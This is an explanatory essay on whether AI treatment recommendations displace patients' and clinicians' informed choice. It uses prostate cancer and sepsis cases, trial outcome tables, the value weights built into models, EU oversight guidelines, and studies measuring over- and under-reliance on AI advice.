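# Human agency and oversight in decision support: do AI recommendations displace informed choice?

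## What is a decision-support model, and what is an informed choice?

A decision-support model is software that predicts an outcome, ranks options or recommends one, while a person keeps the formal authority to decide. *What Is the Role of Explainability in Medical Artificial Intelligence?* (Hildt, 2025) gives medical examples such as diagnosing breast cancer, adjusting drug doses and predicting how a patient will respond to chemotherapy. *Autonomy by Design* (Buijsman, Carter and Bermúdez, 2025) counts as decision support any interaction in which a person uses an AI output to make their own decision, including a judge deciding on parole and a driver supervising a partly automated car.

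A person can have the authority to make a decision without using their own judgement to make it. For example, a patient can sign a consent form without looking at any of the alternatives, and the form will look the same as if they had weighed them. Displacement means that the person keeps the authority to decide, but the model's output replaces their own judgement or values. Experiments can partly answer whether AI recommendations do this to clinicians and patients, but the answer also depends on how we define an informed choice, so we need to define it first.

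### Predictions, rankings and recommendations

A prediction states what is likely. For example, hospitals use an alert from the health-records company Epic to detect patients at risk of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The alert does not name a treatment, although Buijsman and colleagues note that hospitals install it to get clinicians to act. Di Palma, De Benedictis and colleagues (2026), in *A Relational Framework for Artificial Intelligence-Assisted Shared Decision Making*, warn that a score of 0.82 is not necessarily an 82 percent probability. To be one, it needs a defined outcome, a time horizon, a reference population and evidence that predicted risks match the frequencies clinicians later observe.

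Putting options in a ranked list requires a standard of better and worse in addition to predictions, and the screen may not show that standard. A recommendation shows only one action, so the reader cannot see how close the next-best option was.

Suppose a model predicts that a man with prostate cancer is less likely to have the cancer spread if he chooses surgery over surveillance, but more likely to have lasting erectile dysfunction. Even if both predictions are correct, they justify recommending surgery only if someone has already decided how much risk of erectile dysfunction is worth accepting to reduce the risk of the cancer spreading. Di Palma and colleagues make the same distinction between prediction and preference.

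### Two patients

That man is the first of two running cases. His cancer has not spread beyond the prostate, and he can choose between surveillance (regular tests, with treatment if the cancer advances), surgery to remove the prostate, and radiotherapy. The best comparison of the three comes from ProtecT, a British trial that randomly assigned 1,643 men to active monitoring, surgery or radiotherapy. Hamdy, Donovan and colleagues (2023) reported the men's outcomes after a median of 15 years. The erectile dysfunction figures in the last row below come from a separate analysis, *Functional and quality of life outcomes of localised prostate cancer treatments*.

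| Outcome | Active monitoring | Surgery | Radiotherapy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Death from prostate cancer, 15 years | 3.1% | 2.2% | 2.9% |
| Spread of the cancer (metastasis), 15 years | 9.4% | 4.7% | 5.0% |
| Clinical progression, 15 years | 25.9% | 10.5% | 11.0% |
| Erectile dysfunction, 6 years | 53% | 85% | 74% |

The differences in deaths from prostate cancer could have been due to chance, but surgery and radiotherapy roughly halved the number of men whose cancer spread. The last row is somewhat less certain because it groups men by the treatment they actually had and includes men who chose their own, with statistical adjustment for how the groups differed at the start. Among the monitored men, 35% had erectile dysfunction at the start. For many men, monitoring also delayed treatment. By the end of follow-up, 61% of the men assigned to monitoring had received surgery or radiotherapy, while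 24% were alive and had never had any treatment for the cancer.

*From Radical Treatment to Structured Active Surveillance* (Rodríguez-Parras, Román-Ramos and colleagues, 2026) points out that ProtecT relied mainly on a blood test for prostate-specific antigen (PSA), whereas surveillance today also uses MRI scans and planned repeat biopsies, so the trial's figures do not transfer directly to a man starting surveillance now. The recommended options also depend on his risk group. NICE, which writes clinical guidelines for England, says in *Quality statement 2* that clinicians should offer surveillance first to men in the lowest-risk group. For the next group up, Prostate Cancer UK's *Evidence based resources* summarise the guideline's advice as a choice between surveillance, surgery and radiotherapy, provided that surgery or radiotherapy is suitable. The man in the running case belongs to this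 second group because either his tumour is one grade above the lowest or his PSA level is moderately raised.

For him the decision is preference-sensitive, meaning the best option depends on how he weighs the outcomes. NICE gives clinicians plain numbers to use in that conversation. After ten years, 98 of 100 men offered surveillance had not died of prostate cancer, compared with 99 of 100 offered either of the other treatments.

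The second patient has sepsis and may be confused or unconscious. Within hours, a doctor must decide how much intravenous fluid to give, and how much of a drug to raise the blood pressure. Too little of either can deprive the organs of blood, and too much fluid can build up in the lungs. Most patients in this condition want to survive, so the difficulty is largely technical. Nobody can be sure which doses will save them. The patient's values still matter, since some patients have refused intensive care in advance, but here the doctor's judgement is most at risk of being displaced.

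### What a recommendation can displace

An informed choice has five parts: knowing the options, understanding their likely outcomes, weighing them by one's own values, choosing voluntarily and having the authority to choose. Philosophers who write about autonomy divide the subject differently but cover many of the same points. Buijsman and colleagues require competence, meaning capacities such as planning and self-control, and authenticity, meaning that the values that motivate a person are really their own. Delft Design for Values' *Design for Human Autonomy* (2025) describes autonomy as the capability to make intentional decisions, as freedom from outside interference and as responsibility, which includes being able to give reasons.

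Now imagine that the urologist's software displays one line, recommending surgery, and that the man signs the form.

He may never have understood that he was choosing among three options, not just accepting or refusing surgery. A consultation that begins with a recommendation for surgery easily becomes a conversation about dates and recovery times, with surveillance mentioned only as what happens if he refuses. Hildt argues that autonomous decisions require adequate knowledge of the options, and that a person given unexplained output can only decide whether to rely on it.

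A patient may also know his options but not their outcomes. If he is told that surgery came out best, he might well assume that it will help him live longer. The ProtecT results give him little reason to think so, though they do suggest a lower risk of the cancer spreading. He would presumably want to hear that together with the 85% figure for erectile dysfunction.

The loss of his values is harder to spot, because the software can produce an answer without anyone asking him what he wants. A model built to maximise the years before the cancer progresses will tend to favour surgery, even for a man who would accept some extra risk of spread to protect his sex life. A more elaborate model might estimate his preferences from his medical records and the choices of similar men. Di Palma and colleagues object to this wherever the patient can speak for himself. Old records reflect old circumstances,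 so they think a predicted preference should prompt a question and leave the decision open. Buijsman and colleagues raise the possibility that working with a model can also change what professionals care about. A patient with no settled priorities could adopt those built into the model in much the same way.

A choice can stop being voluntary even when no one applies pressure. In *The Illusion of Opting in AI-Mediated Consequential Decisions*, Ji (2026) uses the philosopher Edna Ullmann-Margalit's distinction between opting, which is facing a momentous choice as one's own, and drifting, which is entering a future through inertia or procedural momentum. If the biopsy result, the recommendation and a date for the operation all arrive in the same letter, the man may drift into surgery, though he could have phoned to cancel at any point. Ji's argument is conceptual, with examples mostly from careers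 and ambitions, and Ji does not measure how often this happens to patients.

Authority differs from the others because it formally remains when a choice is displaced, though nobody may be exercising it. The urologist defers to the software, the man defers to the urologist, and each assumes that the other weighed the options. If a friend asks him a year later why he had the operation, he can say only that the hospital advised it. That is a weak reason, and it falls short of autonomy in the sense of responsibility that Delft Design for Values describes.

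A person can follow advice and still make an informed choice. A man does so if he knows the three options, cares most about stopping the cancer from spreading, and agrees to surgery because the model and his urologist both favour it. Arguably, so does a man who understands the stakes and prefers to let his doctor decide. Buijsman and colleagues accept that some loss of autonomy is harmless, as when a programmer becomes worse at coding alone but produces better code with AI help, but they regard losing control over one's decisions and values as much more serious. To distinguish displacement from well-informed agreement, one would have to find out what the man knew and wanted, and whether he would have accepted the opposite recommendation just as easily.

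### Automation bias, agency and oversight

The usual worry about the sepsis doctor is automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on automated advice. It leads to two kinds of error. The first is following wrong advice, as when the model recommends another litre of fluid for a patient whose heart is already failing, and the doctor gives it though she would have held back on her own. The second is failing to act because nothing prompted it, as when a patient on the ward grows feverish and confused, but the staff are reassured because the sepsis alert has not gone off.

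Buijsman and colleagues trace part of the problem to missing warning signs. Radiologists can see when a patient fails to hold their breath during an MRI scan, and they pause the scan because they know the image will be poor. Most AI systems give no comparable sign that a case is outside what they can handle. Confidence scores are an unreliable substitute, since small changes to an input can produce a badly wrong answer with high confidence. Users therefore have general claims about accuracy but little to help them judge the answer in a particular case.

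People sometimes reject advice they should have followed, which is called under-reliance, whereas over-reliance is following advice they should have rejected. Hildt describes a model that analysed calls to Copenhagen's emergency line and alerted dispatchers to suspected cardiac arrests. On recorded calls, the model had identified more cardiac arrests than the dispatchers had, and faster. Yet in a randomised trial, dispatchers who received its alerts did not identify significantly more cardiac arrests than dispatchers working without them. They seem to have neglected the alerts. No one has studied why, although the model's many false alarms and lack of explanations are plausible causes. A dispatcher who ignores a correct alert keeps her own judgement intact but serves the caller worse, so preserving human judgement cannot be the only thing that matters.

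Human agency is a person's ability to form and act on their own judgement about a decision. Human oversight is the ability to notice, question, correct or stop what a system does. A person can have one without the other. The sepsis doctor may be free to override every recommended dose but, after months of accepting them, have no view of her own about what the dose should be. The man with prostate cancer may know exactly what he wants but have no way to discover that the software used the wrong PSA result. Di Palma and colleagues call oversight superficial when the professional in charge lacks the training, time, information or authority to challenge the output.

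### The European guidelines

The phrase "human agency and oversight" became common in policy through the High-Level Expert Group on AI, an independent group that the European Commission set up in June 2018. The group presented its ethics guidelines on 8 April 2019, after a consultation that drew more than 500 comments on a draft. The European Commission's *Ethics guidelines for trustworthy AI* (2019) lists human agency and oversight first among its seven requirements. Under this requirement, AI systems should empower people, "allowing them to make informed decisions", and proper oversight mechanisms should be in place.

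After a pilot phase in the second half of 2019, the High-Level Expert Group on AI turned the requirements into a questionnaire for organisations that build, buy or use AI, *The Assessment List for Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence (ALTAI)* (2020). Two of its questions bear directly on whether AI displaces informed choice. The first is whether the system could affect human autonomy by making end-users over-reliant on it. The second is whether it could interfere with their decision-making "in any other unintended and undesirable way". For each, the group also asks whether the organisation has procedures to prevent this. Other questions cover whether people know that advice came from an algorithm, whether those who oversee the system have had specific training, and whether they can stop an operation safely.

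The High-Level Expert Group on AI distinguishes three arrangements for human oversight. A human "in the loop" can intervene in every decision the system makes, though according to the glossary this is often neither possible nor desirable. A human "on the loop" can intervene during design and monitors the system in operation. A human "in command" oversees the system's activity as a whole and decides whether and when to use it. The urologist and the sepsis doctor are both in the loop, at least formally.

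Organisations complete the list themselves, and it has no legal force. Binding duties came later, with the EU's AI Act. The group also does not define over-reliance or explain how to measure it, so a hospital could truthfully answer that it has a procedure against over-reliance without knowing how often its doctors accept bad advice.

The glossary's definitions create a further difficulty for the prostate case. An end-user is someone who uses the system, and a "subject" is someone it affects. In the clinic the urologist is the end-user and the patient is the subject, but both questions about autonomy refer to end-users. The list covers whether subjects know of the algorithm's role and whether anyone would detect harm to them, but it does not directly address whether the patient's choice of treatment was his own. Ji similarly complains that research on human oversight usually centres on the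 professional who operates the system and pays less attention to the person who has to live with the result. If the patient had consulted the software himself at home, he would count as an end-user, and the questions about over-reliance and interference would apply to him.

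## How does a model arrive at a treatment recommendation, and what does it leave out?

A model arrives at a treatment recommendation in three steps. It estimates how likely each outcome is under each option, multiplies each probability by a weight for how good or bad the outcome is, and recommends the option with the best total. If the outcomes are all harms, the total for one option is

harm score = (weight of harm A × probability of harm A) + (weight of harm B × probability of harm B) + …

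and the model recommends the option with the lowest score.

As the prostate case showed, data can in principle settle the probabilities, but not the weights. A model has weights even if its developers never write them down. A model that recommends whichever treatment has the lowest predicted mortality gives death a weight of one, and gives pain, disability and time in hospital a weight of zero.

### Two models for sepsis

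Sivaraman, Levin and colleagues (2026), in *Indirect Influences of Artificial Intelligence Advice on Complex Sepsis Treatment Decisions*, study a model built to help doctors decide how much fluid and how much vasopressor (a drug that raises blood pressure) to give patients with sepsis. It learned from the records of 21,065 intensive care patients with probable sepsis, divided into four-hour periods. The researchers corrupted parts of the records and trained a neural network to restore them. Through this training, the network learned to represent each patient as a list of numbers, with similar lists for similar patients.

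For a new patient, the model finds the 100 most similar cases and sorts them by the treatment they received. Four choices for fluid (none, up to a litre, more than a litre, or diuretics, which remove fluid) and three for vasopressors (none, one or several) make twelve possible plans. The model then calculates the share of these similar patients on each plan who died in hospital and recommends the plan with the lowest share.

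A doctor can follow this logic easily, but the estimates are fragile. A hundred patients spread over twelve plans average about eight per plan, and when only ten patients received a plan, one more death raises its estimated mortality by ten percentage points. The estimates can also reflect doctors' reasons for choosing a treatment. In one example from the study, the model recommends stopping fluids and gradually withdrawing all vasopressors. Doctors tend to do that when a patient is already improving, so the low mortality may be partly due to that recovery rather than the plan. The on-screen statement that the plan "was associated with the lowest risk of mortality in this admission" is accurate, but a busy reader could easily take it to mean that the plan lowers the risk.

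Defining success as survival "in this admission" is also a value judgement. A patient who dies a week after going home counts as a success, as does one who survives with permanent kidney damage. The researchers left out patients with orders for comfort care only, and comfort care is not one of the twelve plans, so the model cannot recommend it even for a patient who would want it.

*The Artificial Intelligence Clinician learns optimal treatment strategies for sepsis* (Komorowski, Celi and colleagues, 2018) introduced the AI Clinician, which uses reinforcement learning, a method in which a program learns which actions bring the highest total reward over a series of steps. The developers sorted patients' records into 750 states of health and the possible treatments into 25 combinations of fluid and vasopressor doses. The program used data from 13,666 admissions to count how often each combination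 led from one state to another over four hours. At the end of a patient's course, it received a reward of +100 if the patient survived for 90 days and −100 if the patient died.

The value of giving treatment *a* to a patient in state *s* is then

Q(s, a) = Σ P(s′ | s, a) × [R(s′) + 0.99 × max Q(s′, a′)]

For each treatment, the program multiplies the value of every possible next state s′ by the probability of reaching it, then adds up the results. The value of a next state is any reward R received there plus the value of the best treatment available from then on, reduced by 1% for each four-hour step. If 80% of patients survive after a given choice, its value is about 0.8 × 100 − 0.2 × 100 = 60 before that reduction. The program recommends the treatment with the highest value. Unlike Sivaraman's model, it takes into account which treatments will be best later.

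The developers' choice of reward reflects their values. Komorowski, Celi and colleagues (2019), in *Understanding the Artificial Intelligence Clinician and optimal treatment strategies for sepsis*, say that they chose 90-day survival "as this is what matters to patients". They were replying to Jeter and colleagues, who had stressed the short-term goal of avoiding low blood pressure. Komorowski and colleagues point to trials in which treatments that improved blood pressure, urine output or oxygen levels led to worse survival, and say that doctors often give too much fluid to make those numbers look good. This is a strong argument for rewarding survival over blood pressure, but a weaker one for rewarding survival alone, since the reward is +100 whether a patient goes home well or needs dialysis for life.

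For safety, the developers allowed the AI Clinician to recommend only treatments that doctors had given fairly often. In 513 of the 750 states, patients had received its preferred treatment more than 5% of the time. The restriction makes extreme suggestions less likely, but it also prevents the program from recommending treatments that doctors rarely use. Sivaraman's model also leaves out some options. A doctor might give a little fluid and add a vasopressor only if the patient does not respond, but the model cannot recommend this because none of its twelve plans is conditional.

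In 2019, Komorowski and colleagues described the AI Clinician as "nowhere near ready" to recommend doses directly to patients. Some of the same researchers later examined how it handled four clinical hazards (Festor, Jia and colleagues, 2022, *Assuring the safety of AI-based clinical decision support systems*). By 2023 they were evaluating it prospectively, according to *Quantifying the impact of AI recommendations with explanations on prescription decision making* (Nagendran, Festor and colleagues, 2023).

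### Testing recommendations on old records

Sivaraman and colleagues tested their model on the records of 6,928 patients who were not in its training data. The records could not show how these patients would have fared if doctors had always followed the model, so the researchers estimated this using weighted importance sampling. This method averages the patients' outcomes, giving more weight to stretches of care in which doctors did what the model would have recommended.

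To compute that average, the researchers scored outcomes using a scale from earlier work. Survival adds 15 points and death subtracts 15. Each one-point improvement in the SOFA score, a standard measure of organ failure, adds 0.125. The gap between survival and death therefore counts as much as 240 one-point improvements in organ function. Someone had to choose this weight too, though it may be a reasonable one.

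Overall, the model's recommendations scored 2.97 points higher than the doctors' decisions (95% confidence interval 1.22 to 4.61). The researchers then looked separately at four kinds of complex case.

| Kind of complex case | Model's score minus doctors' score | Change in that difference from other cases |
|---|---|---|
| Plausible treatments differ widely | −1.43 (−4.21 to 1.83) | −4.83 (−8.11 to −1.29) |
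| Abnormal values in at least five body systems or test groups | −2.98 (−6.24 to 1.38) | −6.00 (−9.73 to −1.42) |
| At least four plausible treatments | −1.70 (−4.97 to 3.72) | −4.78 (−8.56 to 0.82) |
| Severe organ failure (SOFA of 10 or more) | 2.37 (−1.28 to 5.37) | −0.14 (−4.26 to 3.19) |

When the plausible treatments differed widely or many test results were abnormal, the model lost a significant part of its advantage. It may even have done worse than the doctors, but the intervals in the middle column all include zero, so the result is inconclusive. Severe illness alone made little difference, which suggests that conflicting signs and options cause the problem. Doctors are most likely to want advice in these cases, and they could not see the problem from the model's good overall average.

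The method itself is also open to some doubt. When Jeter and colleagues applied it to sepsis records, a policy of giving no drugs usually scored higher than the doctors. Komorowski and colleagues replied that when the method scores such a policy, it discards every patient who received a drug, which leaves only the healthiest. They deny that the AI Clinician benefited in the same way, because it recommends more vasopressor than doctors give. They are probably right that it did not simply learn to do nothing. Still, their reply shows that the method can make a terrible policy look good, and they accept that it provides little evidence where the program and doctors disagree. Sivaraman and colleagues call their own score an imperfect stand-in for patients' survival, and they also tested how physicians respond to the model's advice.

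### The prostate decision as a calculation

Most patients with sepsis would agree that survival comes first, but the man with prostate cancer has no such agreed priority to rely on. Suppose a model compares only surgery and monitoring, and includes only two harms: the cancer spreading and urine leaking badly enough to need pads.

In the ProtecT trial, the cancer had spread after 15 years in 9.4% of the monitoring group and 4.7% of the surgery group. The same men filled in questionnaires for up to 12 years. Donovan, Hamdy and colleagues report in *Patient-Reported Outcomes 12 Years after Localized Prostate Cancer Treatment* that by the twelfth year about 11% of the monitoring group and 24% of the surgery group wore at least one pad a day for urine leakage.

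Let needing pads have a weight of 1 and metastasis a weight of *w*. For every 100 men, the harm scores are

monitoring: 9.4w + 11

surgery: 4.7w + 24

Surgery prevents 4.7 cases of metastasis and leaves 13 more men needing pads, so the two scores are equal when w = 13 ÷ 4.7, or about 2.8. The model should recommend monitoring if the man thinks metastasis is twice as bad as needing pads, and surgery if he thinks it is five times as bad, even though the predictions are the same in both cases.

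Many men would put the weight far above 2.8 because metastatic cancer can be fatal. But the example leaves out most of what the man might care about, including the third treatment, radiotherapy. Between 3% and 8% of the radiotherapy group used pads in years 7 to 12, and the cancer spread in 5.0%. The table adds radiotherapy, using the 8% figure, and then adds stool leakage at least once a week, which affected 12% of the radiotherapy group and 6% of each of the other two groups by year 12. Lower scores are better.

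| Weights, with needing pads as 1 | Monitoring | Surgery | Radiotherapy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Metastasis 2 | 29.8 | 33.4 | 18.0 |
| Metastasis 5 | 58.0 | 47.5 | 33.0 |
| Metastasis 2, leakage of stool 3 | 47.8 | 51.4 | 54.0 |

If the calculation includes only metastasis and pad use, radiotherapy ranks above monitoring whatever the weights, because it does better on both. Surgery would rank above radiotherapy only if metastasis counted as more than 50 times as bad as pad use, and even that depends on a difference of one man (26 cases of metastasis after surgery, 27 after radiotherapy). Adding stool leakage with a weight of 3 moves radiotherapy from first place to last. A developer who left that outcome out, perhaps because the hospital's records did not contain it, would have changed the recommendation without thinking about values.

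The recommendation also depends on how developers measure the same symptom. Instead of counting pads, they could count men who said that leakage interfered with their lives to a moderate or large extent. By year 12, 15% of men reported this after surgery and 11% with monitoring, a gap of only 4 points. The recommendation would then switch from monitoring to surgery at a weight of about 0.85 instead of 2.8.

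The choice of when to measure outcomes has a similar effect. Seven years into the trial, 30% of the monitoring group had erections firm enough for intercourse, compared with 27% after radiotherapy and 18% after surgery. By year 12, the three groups had converged at 13 to 17%. A model that used only the twelve-year figures would show almost no difference in erectile function between surgery and the other options, and would leave out earlier years that a man of 62 might value highly. Some outcomes favour surgery. At year 12, 34% of the surgery group got up to urinate at least twice a night, compared with 47% of the monitoring group.

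Even the weight on metastasis depends partly on uncertain facts, such as how often spread leads to death. A developer who assumes it usually does might make the weight very large. But of the 22 monitored men whose cancer had spread by year 10, only 3 had died of it by year 15. Hamdy and colleagues conclude that spread may be a poor stand-in for lethal disease in men like these, though the numbers are small.

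Donovan and colleagues set no threshold for how large a difference must be to matter, so that patients could judge by their own values. They report that under one commonly recommended standard, the only clinically relevant difference at year 7 was in urinary leakage between surgery and radiotherapy. Software that used this standard to filter outcomes would have left out any information about the man's sex life.

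### Whose weights?

The ethicist Rosalind McDougall argued in 2019 that systems with built-in weights risk bringing back paternalism, in which the doctor decides what is good for the patient. Her example was Watson for Oncology, an IBM system that ranked cancer treatments. *Ethics of AI in Medicine* makes the same argument, and objects that Watson ranked treatments by how much they lengthened life and ignored quality of life. According to *AI and the need for justification (to the patient)*, Watson sorted chemotherapy regimens into "recommended", "for consideration" and "not recommended". These labels look like medical findings, so a woman who would give up two months of life to avoid severe nausea might find the regimen that suits her best listed under "for consideration" and have no way to know that her own priorities would have put it first.

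*Ethics of AI in Medicine* defines paternalism as acting in someone's best interests against their expressed preference. By that definition, Watson's ranking was not paternalistic, because the system had no information about the patient's preferences. A doctor who pressed the ranking on an unwilling patient would be acting paternalistically. The more likely danger is that the patient never expresses a preference, because the label "recommended" makes the decision seem already made. This is closer to displacing the patient's choice than to paternalism, and it can happen even when the doctor applies no pressure.

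McDougall proposed making such systems value-flexible, so that each patient's priorities determine the ranking. In the prostate example, the man would enter his own value of *w*. Debrabander and Mertes, who returned to the Watson case in 2022, argue that how the system presents its results can also affect a patient's autonomy. If so, adjustable weights will not help much when the screen still presents a single treatment as the best.

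In practice, few people can say whether metastasis is two or four times as bad as needing pads when they have experienced neither. Donovan and colleagues note that the same leakage bothers people very differently depending on their age, work and social life. A number that a man picks on a slider in the week of his diagnosis may be nearly as arbitrary as the developer's, but it will look like his considered judgement. It would probably be more useful to show him that the recommendation changes at about 2.8, and then discuss whether he would go above or below that.

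Bjerring and Busch raised a different objection in 2021, about opacity. Suppose a model predicts better than any doctor but nobody can explain how. Doctors would have good reason to follow it, but they could not tell patients why it favours one treatment over another, so patients could not make an informed decision. Alex John London had argued in 2019 that doctors should care more about whether a system is demonstrably accurate than about whether it can be explained, because medicine has long relied on treatments that work for reasons nobody fully understands.

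London's argument works well for the sepsis doctor. She would rather have a reliable dose than a well-explained bad one, though she would need better proof of reliability than a retrospective test provides. The argument is less helpful for the man with prostate cancer, because accuracy helps only with the probabilities. He may not need to know how the software calculated a risk of 9.4%, as long as he can see the figure and has good reason to trust it. But he does need the list of options, their outcomes and the goal used to rank them, and developers could disclose all of these even if nobody understands the model's inner workings.

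Doctors also apply weights they don't state. A urologist who advises surgery has balanced the risk of the cancer spreading against the risk of urinary leakage, and may never have said how. In the ProtecT trial, many men gave up monitoring in the early years without any evidence that their cancer had advanced. Hamdy and colleagues attributed this to anxiety in the patients or their doctors. Removing the software would not make such decisions neutral. Software might improve on them, since its developers can publish a weight and change it. *The impact of artificial intelligence on the person-centred, doctor-patient relationship* acknowledges that some AI tools could increase patients' autonomy. But a patient can ask his urologist what he would give up by choosing differently, and a second urologist may weigh the risks another way. If every hospital in a region buys the same software, every patient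 there gets the same weights.

### What a bare recommendation omits

In the experiment by Nagendran and colleagues, the AI Clinician's advice appeared as one dose of fluid and one dose of vasopressor, with no range or measure of confidence. Developers often try to improve on this by adding an explanation, such as a list of the inputs that most influenced the output. Such a list might help a doctor spot a mistyped blood pressure, but it doesn't show whether another treatment was nearly as good. Komorowski and colleagues concede that their own list shows which inputs influenced the AI Clinician's advice in general and does not explain its advice for an individual patient.

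A contextual explanation instead gives a person what they need to compare the recommendation with the alternatives. *The Future Ethics of Artificial Intelligence in Medicine* sets a similar standard for doctors, who must understand the benefits, harms and trade-offs before they can explain them to a patient. A contextual explanation has five parts.

An explanation of a treatment recommendation should begin with the alternatives, including any that the model could not evaluate. A man with prostate cancer should see surveillance and radiotherapy listed beside surgery. A doctor treating sepsis should know that the software never evaluates conditional plans or comfort care.

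Each alternative should then come with its likely outcomes, in plain numbers and over the same period. For the man, these would cover death, spread of the disease, leakage of urine and stool, erection problems and disturbed nights, even if the model did not use them all. The numbers should also show how far the recommended option is ahead of the next best.

An explanation can state the model's goal in one sentence. For Sivaraman's model, that sentence could be "This ranking is based only on minimising deaths during this hospital stay." For a preference-sensitive decision, the explanation should also include what change in priorities would reverse the recommendation.

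The reader can see from the evidence where the numbers come from and whom they describe. The men in ProtecT were mostly white and joined before MRI scans became routine in surveillance. The sepsis doctor would want to know how many of the 100 similar patients received the recommended plan, how many of them died, and that no one assigned their treatments at random.

Finally, the explanation should describe the uncertainty in the estimates and in whether the model suits the patient. A mortality estimate of 10% is unreliable if it comes from one death among ten patients. And if a patient has the conflicting signs that the model handled relatively poorly in testing, the doctor should learn that before she reads the dose. Sivaraman and colleagues suggest that software could flag such cases, since the measures they used to identify complex cases can be computed from a patient's record.

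## When is it reasonable to follow the model, and how is reliance measured?

A doctor who accepts nineteen of a model's last twenty recommendations may have stopped thinking, or she may have noticed that the model is usually right. The hospital's records would look the same either way. People often sensibly defer to better-informed sources. A GP who accepts a radiologist's reading of a scan has used her judgement to decide whom to trust, and she would probably call the radiologist if the report described the wrong knee. Agreement with a model therefore does not show that it has displaced informed choice. To distinguish displacement from sensible deference, researchers need a standard for when following advice is reasonable and a way to measure how much people follow it.

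### The cost of thinking

Holstein, Hemmer and colleagues (2026), in *When Thinking Pays Off*, treat the choice as a trade-off between accuracy and effort. A person sees the advice and either accepts it or works out the answer alone. If she wants the best expected result for herself, she accepts when

P_AI ≥ P_H − λ ÷ (γ + β)

P_AI is the probability that the AI's advice is right, and P_H is the probability that the person deciding would be right if she worked it out herself. λ measures the time or mental strain of that work. γ is what she gains from a right decision, and β is what she loses from a wrong one.

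It is reasonable for a person to follow the model when accepting its answer has a higher expected value than working out the answer herself. Accepting is worth P_AI × γ − (1 − P_AI) × β, where P_AI is the probability that the model is right, γ is the gain from a right answer, and β is the loss from a wrong one. Working it out is worth P_H × γ − (1 − P_H) × β − λ, where P_H is the probability that she is right and λ is the effort of thinking it through. If thinking took no effort, she would go with whichever was more likely to be right. Because it does take effort, the model can be somewhat less accurate than she is and still be worth following.

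Suppose the sepsis doctor would choose the best dose 80% of the time on her own, and the model does so 75% of the time. She values a right choice at 6 points and a wrong one at −4, a difference of 10, and subtracts 1 point for the effort of thinking. Accepting the model's advice is worth 0.75 × 6 − 0.25 × 4 = 3.5 points, while thinking for herself is worth 0.80 × 6 − 0.20 × 4 − 1 = 3.0. She would accept advice from any model that is right more than 0.80 − 1 ÷ 10 = 70% of the time. She therefore defers to this one even though she is the better judge, and five more patients in every hundred get the wrong dose than if she had decided herself.

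Her choice is rational given those numbers, but they reflect only her own effort and stakes, while the patient bears most of the harm from a mistake. If γ + β were 100 instead of 10, to reflect the patient's stakes, the model would have to be right 79% of the time to be worth following, so she should do the thinking herself. Her effort also affects other patients, though, because on a busy night, twenty minutes spent on one patient's fluids is time she cannot spend on another.

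The model also simplifies a doctor's work by assuming that she knows both probabilities and either accepts the advice or ignores it. In practice, she could read the advice and check only the part that surprised her.

Holstein and colleagues propose paying a bonus to people who work out the answer themselves and get it right. A bonus of λ ÷ P_H, or 1.25 in the example, exactly cancels the cost of effort. They tested the idea online with 180 people, who had five minutes to classify up to 30 distorted images. Each image came with an AI's suggested label and an indication of the AI's confidence. One group earned 6p for every right answer. A second earned 3p, plus 3p more if they had solved the image themselves. A third earned 3p, plus 6p more if they had solved the image themselves when the AI's confidence was low.

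| | No bonus | Bonus on every image | Bonus only at low AI confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accepted the AI's label without trying | 50.5% | 13.0% | 19.9% |
| Right answers, all images | 64.3% | 63.2% | 65.3% |
| Right answers, images where people usually beat the AI | 49.9% | 48.2% | 57.3% |
| Chose to solve the image, then gave the AI's label | 17.3% | 45.4% | 31.8% |

Both bonuses sharply reduced how often people accepted the AI's label. The evidence that they affected accuracy is much weaker. Holstein and colleagues report the overall differences as statistically significant, but they are only about a tenth of a standard deviation, and groups of 60 people are normally too small to detect a difference of that size. The last row partly reflects people who copied the AI's label to collect the bonus, as some of them said, but it also includes people who honestly reached the same answer. Even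 the targeted bonus led people to reject good advice. On images where the AI was usually better, they accepted its label 52% of the time, compared with 73% without a bonus.

The experiment shows that people's reliance depends heavily on what they gain by thinking for themselves. However, sorting blurry pictures is very different from treating sepsis, and hospitals are unlikely to pay doctors for each answer they reach independently. A hospital that gives its doctors two minutes per patient makes independent thinking harder, and more training in the dangers of automation bias would not change that.

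### Measuring reliance

For advice that comes as a number, researchers often use the weight of advice:

weight of advice = (final answer − first answer) ÷ (advice − first answer)

Suppose a doctor plans to give 100 ml of fluid an hour, the model recommends 300, and she settles on 200. Her weight of advice is (200 − 100) ÷ (300 − 100) = 0.5, so she moved halfway toward the recommendation.

The measure shows how far she moved but not whether she should have. If 100 ml was right, moving halfway made her decision worse. A group average of 0.5 could mean that every doctor compromised, or that half ignored the model and half copied it. When her first answer matches the advice, the formula divides by zero, so it can't measure cases where the model only made her more confident. It also doesn't apply to the man with prostate cancer, because there is no halfway point between surgery and surveillance.

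When advice is either right or wrong, researchers can calculate two rates. The over-reliance rate is the share of cases with a correct first answer and wrong advice in which the person gave up their answer. The under-reliance rate is the share of cases with a wrong first answer and correct advice in which the person did not take the advice.

Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026), in *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, report the figures needed to calculate both over-reliance and under-reliance. Each of 46 doctors answered 16 multiple-choice questions about skin disease, first alone and then after seeing a language model's answer and its sources. In 48 decisions the doctor was initially right and the model wrong. The doctors gave up their right answer in 17 of these, an over-reliance rate of 35%, though with so few decisions the true rate could plausibly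 be anywhere from 22% to 49%. In 171 decisions the model was right and the doctor initially wrong, and the doctors did not take the model's advice in 61, an under-reliance rate of 36%. Their overall accuracy still rose from 70.8% to 82.6%, because the model was right far more often when they disagreed, so accuracy alone would not have shown the over-reliance.

Small differences in definition can change these rates a lot. In *Human-AI Co-reasoning for Clinical Diagnosis with Evidence-Integrated Language Agent* (2026), doctors who saw an AI's advice corrected between 35.4% and 47.2% of their wrong diagnoses. These are shares of all wrong first diagnoses, whether or not the AI had the right answer, so they aren't directly comparable to the 64% in Chanda's study. Measured the same way, Chanda's doctors corrected 110 of 215 wrong first diagnoses, or 51%.

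The rates also leave out much of what doctors do with advice. Sivaraman, Morrison and colleagues (2025), in *Over-Relying on Reliance*, point out that clinicians often follow only part of a recommendation, such as the vasopressor dose but not the fluid. They add that a wrong diagnosis can still help if it prompts a doctor to order a useful test. And if the doctor and the model make the same mistake, neither rate includes it.

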